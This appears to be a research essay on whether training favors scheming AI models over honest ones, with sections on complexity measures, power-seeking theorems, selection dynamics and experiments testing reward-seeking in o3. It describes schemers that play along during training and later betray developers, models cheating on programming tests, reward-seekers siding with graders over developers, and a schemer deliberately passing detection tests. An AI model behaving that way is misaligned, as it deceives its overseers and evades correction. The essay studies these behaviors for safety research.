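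The claim has an exception, "unless we put in a lot of very specific information", and training does put it in. The author gave an example from biology. Of all the DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would produce something like a blob of brain and only a vanishing fraction would give the animal legs, but evolution made legs common. The commenter gave illustrative numbers for the chance that a superintelligent network is friendly: less than one in 10^9,999 for a random network, roughly 20% for one that starts from a pretrained model, and perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter said these were the first numbers to come to mind, and that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes the odds.

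### Before and after training

"Most goals are misaligned" can mean that a goal chosen at random before training is rarely the intended one, or that the goal a model has after training is rarely the intended one. People often treat these as the same claim, but the first can be true while the second is false.

Suppose the intended goal starts with a weight of 2^(−50), about one in 10^15, and training then removes every goal that leads to different behavior. Suppose also that in a model too simple to scheme, the other surviving goals have a total weight of 2^(−55). The intended goal then has 32 times their combined weight, so the probability that the model has it is 97%. If the model can scheme, and schemers' goals with a total weight of 2^(−30) also survive, that probability falls to about one in a million. The intended goal had the same weight before training in both cases, so we can't predict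 the outcome from that weight alone.

| Measure | Before training, the intended goal is rare | After training, the intended goal is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every function | True | True, but the measure also predicts that networks can't learn addition |
| Description length, in an ordinary language chosen beforehand | True, unless the goal has a very short description | Depends on how much weight the surviving schemers and proxies have |
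| Parameter-space volume | True, since almost no random network does anything useful | Unknown, because nobody has measured it for goals |
| Computation time | Probably true, since the fastest networks do almost nothing | Less likely to be true of schemers, but fast habits and proxies could survive |

The claim about goals before training holds under every measure in the table, but that isn't guaranteed for other measures. In the rigged language described earlier, "be honest" takes a single bit and gets half the weight. It would be fair to exclude that language because somebody planted the phrase in it, but excluding a measure because it gives friendly goals too much weight would be circular, since "every reasonable measure" would then agree by definition. Pretrained models are the hard case, because a measure based on how easily one can redirect them might favor goals that people often write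 about, including helpful ones, and it describes how developers actually build these systems.

The claim about goals after training doesn't hold under every reasonable measure. Even a cautious approach, such as giving equal weight to the four kinds of high-scoring model in Carlsmith's example, leaves the intended kind with a one-in-four chance. Most goals would still be misaligned, but the intended goal would be far from rare.

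Both claims also depend on what "aligned" means. On the strictest definition, an aligned model agrees with human values in every conceivable situation. Finite training can't rule out every goal that differs from the intended one only in situations that never arise, so the intended goal will be rare after training under most measures. But this definition also makes harmless models count as misaligned. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, the frog does equally well either way. They think a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aligned in every sense that matters.

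If "likely to meet" means situations like those in training, many current systems pass this looser test, so the claim about goals after training is false for them. But circumstances change. Langosco and colleagues give the example of evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love.

A definition suited to the debate about scheming would require a model to do what its developers intend in every situation it will actually face, including any in which it could take power. Differences that appear only in imaginary situations would no longer count as misalignment, as they do under the strict definition, and good behavior in training would not be enough to qualify as aligned. More than one goal may also be acceptable. The commenter who defended the claim about all measures allowed that one might want an AI system to accept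 correction or defer to people instead of sharing their values. If a thousand goals of equal weight were acceptable, their combined weight would be a thousand times that of any one of them, a gain of about ten bits. That would hardly matter against odds of one in 10^9,999, but it would cancel much of a 20-bit disadvantage relative to schemers.

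## What would a measure-robust argument have to show?

To predict what training produces, an argument would have to show that one kind of goal is simpler than another by every measure, that the difference is large enough to matter, and that nothing else in training cancels it.

Let A and B be two kinds of model, such as honest models and schemers, and let M be a set of complexity measures. For each measure m in M, let Δ_m be how much simpler A is than B, and let a_m be how strongly training favors that sort of simplicity, in bits of odds per unit of m. (Ten bits of odds means about 1,000 to 1.) Let R be the bits of odds that A gains or loses because it earns different rewards from B, and T the bits it gains or loses from the path training takes, including the starting point. If these influences simply add up,

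log₂ [P(A) / P(B)] = a_m Δ_m + R + T.

The claim that training favors A is measure-robust if the right-hand side is positive for every m in M. In words, someone making such an argument has to do six things:

1. Choose M without regard to the conclusion, using criteria like those set out earlier for plausible measures.
2. Show that A is simpler by every measure in M, taking into account all the models of each kind and not just convenient examples.
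3. State how large the difference is, at a minimum, by each measure.
4. Show that training favors simplicity strongly enough for a difference of that size to matter.
5. Show that differences in reward and in training path don't cancel it.
6. Apply the same reasoning to networks that memorize and networks that generalize. If it predicts memorizing, as in Belrose and Pope's parody, something is wrong with it.

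Because measures come in different units, an argument has to give both the size of the complexity difference and the strength of training's bias per unit. A schemer with a rare trigger might raise average sensitivity by only 0.00004. For that difference to shift the odds by ten bits, training would have to shift them by 250,000 bits per unit of average sensitivity, and nobody has estimated that rate.

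Training could also respond to several measures at once, in which case the simplicity term is the sum of a_m Δ_m over all of them. If A is simpler by every measure, the sum is positive whatever the weights, so we don't need to know how much, say, a bit of code counts relative to a step of computation. If even one measure disagrees, the relative weights can decide the result. This is the main reason to show that all the measures agree.

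### One argument for scheming and one against

Hubinger argues from code length, and his reason for choosing that measure wasn't that it favors schemers. But he concedes that schemers need more computation time, so his argument fails requirement 2 if M includes both measures.

We could limit M to description lengths in languages chosen beforehand. The argument then does well against models that have the whole specified goal built in. The gap in description length grows as the specified goal gets more complicated, so it can make up for a weak bias. With a bias strength of 0.01, a gap of 5,000 bits still gives 50 bits of odds, or about 10^15 to 1. But the honest model may only need a pointer to the goal, and then it is undecided which side is simpler. The argument therefore fails requirement 2 even with the narrower M.

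One could argue instead that a schemer is an honest model with extra parts. This generalizes the earlier case of the fast schemer, which adds a second goal and a test for the end of training to an honest program. The additions make the program longer, use more parameters and take more time. Unlike in Hubinger's argument, these measures agree.

However, the slow schemer doesn't store the specified goal, and it can be shorter than the honest program. The argument therefore also fails requirement 2 if it is meant to cover all schemers. If it covers only those that store the specified goal, it fails requirement 3, because the extra parts might take thousands of parameters or almost none.

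| Requirement | Schemers have the shortest code | A schemer is an honest model with extra parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent choice of measures | Met | Met |
| 2. Same direction by every measure | Fails | Fails for all schemers, but holds by three measures for those that store the specified goal |
| 3. Minimum size | Met only against built-in goals | Fails, because nobody has measured the extra parts |
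| 4. Strong enough bias | Unknown, but matters less if the gap keeps growing | Unknown |
| 5. Reward and path don't cancel it | Assumed | Assumed |
| 6. No prediction of memorizing | Met | Met for description length, doubtful for computation time |

The last entry is doubtful because looking up a stored answer can be faster than working it out. A preference for speed alone might therefore favor memorizing, so computation time is more plausible as one influence among several than as the only one.

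### Simplicity cannot separate a goal from planning

A few theorems cover whole families of complexity measures at once. One is in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), which examines whether an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation could use simplicity to work out what the agent wants.

Call the agent's complete behavior its policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann split it into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behavior. A pair fits the agent if p(R) = π. At least three absurd pairs always fit:

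- The agent is perfectly rational, and what it wants is to do exactly what it does.
- The agent is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option by its own lights, and wants to do anything except what it does.
- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward function.

A short program can build any of these pairs from π, so each takes at most K(π) + c bits, where K is description length and c is a constant. Running the planner in any fitting pair on its reward function recovers π, so no fitting pair can take fewer than K(π) − c′ bits, for some constant c′. The true account of the agent is therefore at most c + c′ bits simpler than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that it is more complex, because it contains information that the behavior doesn't, such as which of the agent's choices were mistakes.

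The result holds in any description language, although the constants depend on the language. They are small if the language has short programs for a few basic operations, such as changing the sign of a reward function. A language like the rigged one described earlier could make them large.

This conclusion is measure-robust, but negative. It also shows how much Hubinger's argument depends on giving every candidate the same optimization procedure. Suppose a policy takes a million bits to describe. If the agent is perfectly rational, its goal may take nearly all of those bits, but if its planner ignores the goal, the goal takes almost none. Until we specify the planner, behavior alone doesn't determine the complexity of the goal.

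The theorem concerns what an observer can infer, not what training produces, so it doesn't imply that schemers and honest models are equally likely. An honest model and a schemer that eventually betrays its developers also have different policies, so someone who knew the whole policy would foresee the betrayal. The theorem also covers only description length and behavioral evidence. Looking inside a network could help, although researchers would still have to decide which parts count as the goal and which as the planning.

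### Counting shuffled versions of each goal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) takes one goal at a time and counts its permutations, the goals we get by shuffling which outcome has which value. This avoids counting all possible goals.

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. A goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, so there are six possible goals. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of them, so an agent that picks the best outcome shuts down under two goals and stays on under the other four. The same two-to-one ratio holds for any three different values. If staying on let the agent choose among a million outcomes, the ratio would be a million to one.

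The general theorem applies when the agent's decisions are "retargetable", which roughly means that shuffling the goal can change what the agent chooses. If there are n suitable shuffles that each turn a goal favoring shutdown into a different goal favoring staying on, then for every starting goal, at least n times as many of its permutations favor staying on as favor shutdown. The theorem also covers various agents that aren't perfectly rational, including ones that choose partly at random or learn from experience.

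This result holds under any weighting that treats a goal and its permutations alike, and it tolerates some unevenness. If the heaviest permutation has at most r times the weight of the lightest, the ratio of total weights is still at least n/r.

Complexity measures can break this symmetry. "Be shut down" may be easy to describe, while specifying one of a million other outcomes takes about 20 more bits. If each bit halves a goal's weight, r is about a million and cancels n, as in the earlier example of one 30-bit goal and a million 50-bit goals. So "most" in the theorem doesn't mean "most under every measure of simplicity".

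The theorem also doesn't show that a model will scheme. Keeping options open is one reason a schemer might play along, but the theorem doesn't show that a model will form a long-term goal or understand its training. Developers don't pick the reward function they write at random from its permutations. An argument about learned goals would need some reason to think that training is roughly equally likely to produce each permutation of a goal.

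### When agreement among measures is evidence

If several measures did agree that one kind of model was simpler, we would still have to ask how much their agreement shows. Philosophers of biology have debated a similar question about models of evolution. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), Richard Levins proposed that scientists should study a problem with several models, each unrealistic in a different way, and trust the results that the models share.

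William Wimsatt, in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), stressed the word "independent". Agreement can be illusory if the models share an assumption that nobody has noticed. Suppose that three measures each have a 70% chance of identifying which of two goals training favors, and that we start with no idea which it is. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is

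0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%.

If the three always agree because they rest on the same assumption, the chance remains 70%.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober were more skeptical in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993). If we know that one model in a set is true, a result that all the models share must be true. But if we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true, Orzack and Sober saw no reason to count agreement alone as evidence. The models may agree because of how people built them.

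For complexity measures, the equivalent of knowing that one model is true is knowing that M includes the measure training actually favors. If we knew that, agreement on the direction across M would prove it. But nobody knows this about neural networks, and training may not favor any single measure. Agreement then has to count as evidence in the way Wimsatt described, which requires measures that could have been wrong independently of each other.

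Agreement among complexity measures is weaker evidence when the measures share an assumption. In every description language, a schemer has a shorter goal than an honest model with a sufficiently complicated goal built in. Checking more languages would add little, because the comparison always assumes that the honest model's goal has to be written out in full. Estimates based on description length and on parameter counts likewise tend to assume that a goal is a separate part of the network. Agreement between description length and volume would be stronger evidence, since volume applies to whole networks and doesn't need that assumption.

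Levins's reply, also in 1993, gives robustness a more modest use. If a conclusion follows from a core assumption combined with each of several alternatives, and the alternatives cover all the possibilities, then the conclusion depends only on the core. Checking many complexity measures can therefore show that an argument doesn't depend on which one is chosen, but the core assumption still needs to be tested.

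### Selection without a complexity measure

Another approach is to skip complexity and measure which traits training rewards. The Price equation, which George Price developed to describe evolution, gives the change in how common a trait is. In its simplest form, when each answer a model might give becomes more common in proportion to its reward,

change in the trait's share = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward,

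where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two things rise and fall together. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its answers, which earn 0.8 on average, while the others earn 0.6. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 and the average reward is 0.62, so the share rises by about 3 points, to 13%.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this approach on reinforcement learning. In one simulation, the reward depended on a hidden quality of each response, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and these changes closely matched the equation. If no response showed the trait at the start, it couldn't spread. So a trait can become more common even if it isn't itself rewarded, because it tends to appear in responses that are.

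*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose there is enough computing power for 100,000 practice attempts, divided evenly among the kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets 10,000 attempts in which to develop if there are ten kinds, but only 100 if there are a thousand. A strategy that helps everywhere can gain from all 100,000 in either case, as long as what the model learns on one task carries over to the others.

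*Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model. The expected reward in an environment is

p × s + (1 − p) × l,

where p is the chance that the model reasons about reward, s is what it earns when it does, and l is what it earns when it doesn't. Training increases p as long as s is greater than l, but it also improves the local skills behind l. If those skills catch up first, reward-seeking never takes over. More environments help reward-seeking if it transfers between them better than local skills do. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The post acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that every answer either is or isn't reward-seeking.

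None of this requires judging which strategy is simpler. The theory replaces a simplicity bias with the starting rate p, which researchers can in principle measure by sampling from the model. Simplicity might still help explain why that rate is high or low.

The approach works less well when two motives produce the same behavior. If schemers and honest models earn equal reward on every task, the covariance between scheming and reward is zero, and selection doesn't favor either. The outcome then depends on the T term. A scheming motive could still spread by hitchhiking if it happened to accompany more skillful answers in the early model. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's alignment before heavy reinforcement learning affects the result, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in a toy model, which would give common traits an advantage over rare ones.

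Experiments could help measure T by varying the training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. A similar test on language models would show how much a model's later goals depend on the order in which it learned things.

In practice, rewards aren't equal either. Mallen and Shlegeris point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that when a reward signal is flawed, the motives developers intended don't earn the most reward. If one task in a hundred rewards cheating, a reward-seeker will cheat on it and an honest model won't. Over a long training run, the resulting difference in reward could easily outweigh a 50-bit difference in simplicity. Schemers can lose reward too, for example by holding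 back on safety research, so R could favor or count against them.

### Testing for reward-seeking

In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of o3 broke a promise far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader would leave its motive ambiguous. For example, a model that starts using double quotation marks in its code because the grader prefers them may assume that users prefer them too. Giving the grader and a rival authority opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

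Besides honesty, the researchers tested three neutral features of coding style, including the choice between single and double quotation marks. Each model trained on about 20 million tokens of invented documents. For every pair of authorities, they compared how often a feature f appeared under the two opposite beliefs:

gap = logit R(grader wants f, rival doesn't) − logit R(rival wants f, grader doesn't),

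where R is now the rate at which the feature appears, and the logit of a rate is the logarithm of its odds. On this scale, the promise-breaking results become easier to compare. Switching beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version of o3 and by about 2 in the early one.

Across 14 coding tests and four versions of o3, the average gap in the grader's favor grew during training, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When two of those three were set against each other instead, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so the later versions were not just becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

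To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a particular authority and tested whether the gaps revealed which one. They mostly did, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of the four tests. The method also detected differences in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. On one style feature, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

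The evidence that reward-seeking grows over training comes from a single run of one model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the invented documents didn't work well enough. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also describes reward-seeking as only one of several simple motives that training could favor equally.

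Schemers and models that want reward for its own sake may both follow the grader, but a different test could help separate them. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers will try to train the tendency away. A schemer would have reason to refuse, since accepting could cost it the influence it wants later, but an honest model would refuse too. Neither test can identify schemers by itself, but the two together might.

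| Kind of model | When the grader and the developers disagree | When developers offer reward for bad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Follows the developers | Refuses |
| Reward-seeker | Follows the grader | Accepts |
| Schemer | Follows whichever it thinks decides its future | Refuses |

If a schemer believes that the grader's scores shape its future, its pattern of answers differs from both of the others. If it believes that the developers' opinion matters more, it answers as an honest model would. A schemer that recognizes the tests could also deliberately give the honest model's answers. Højmark and colleagues saw a related problem when one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.
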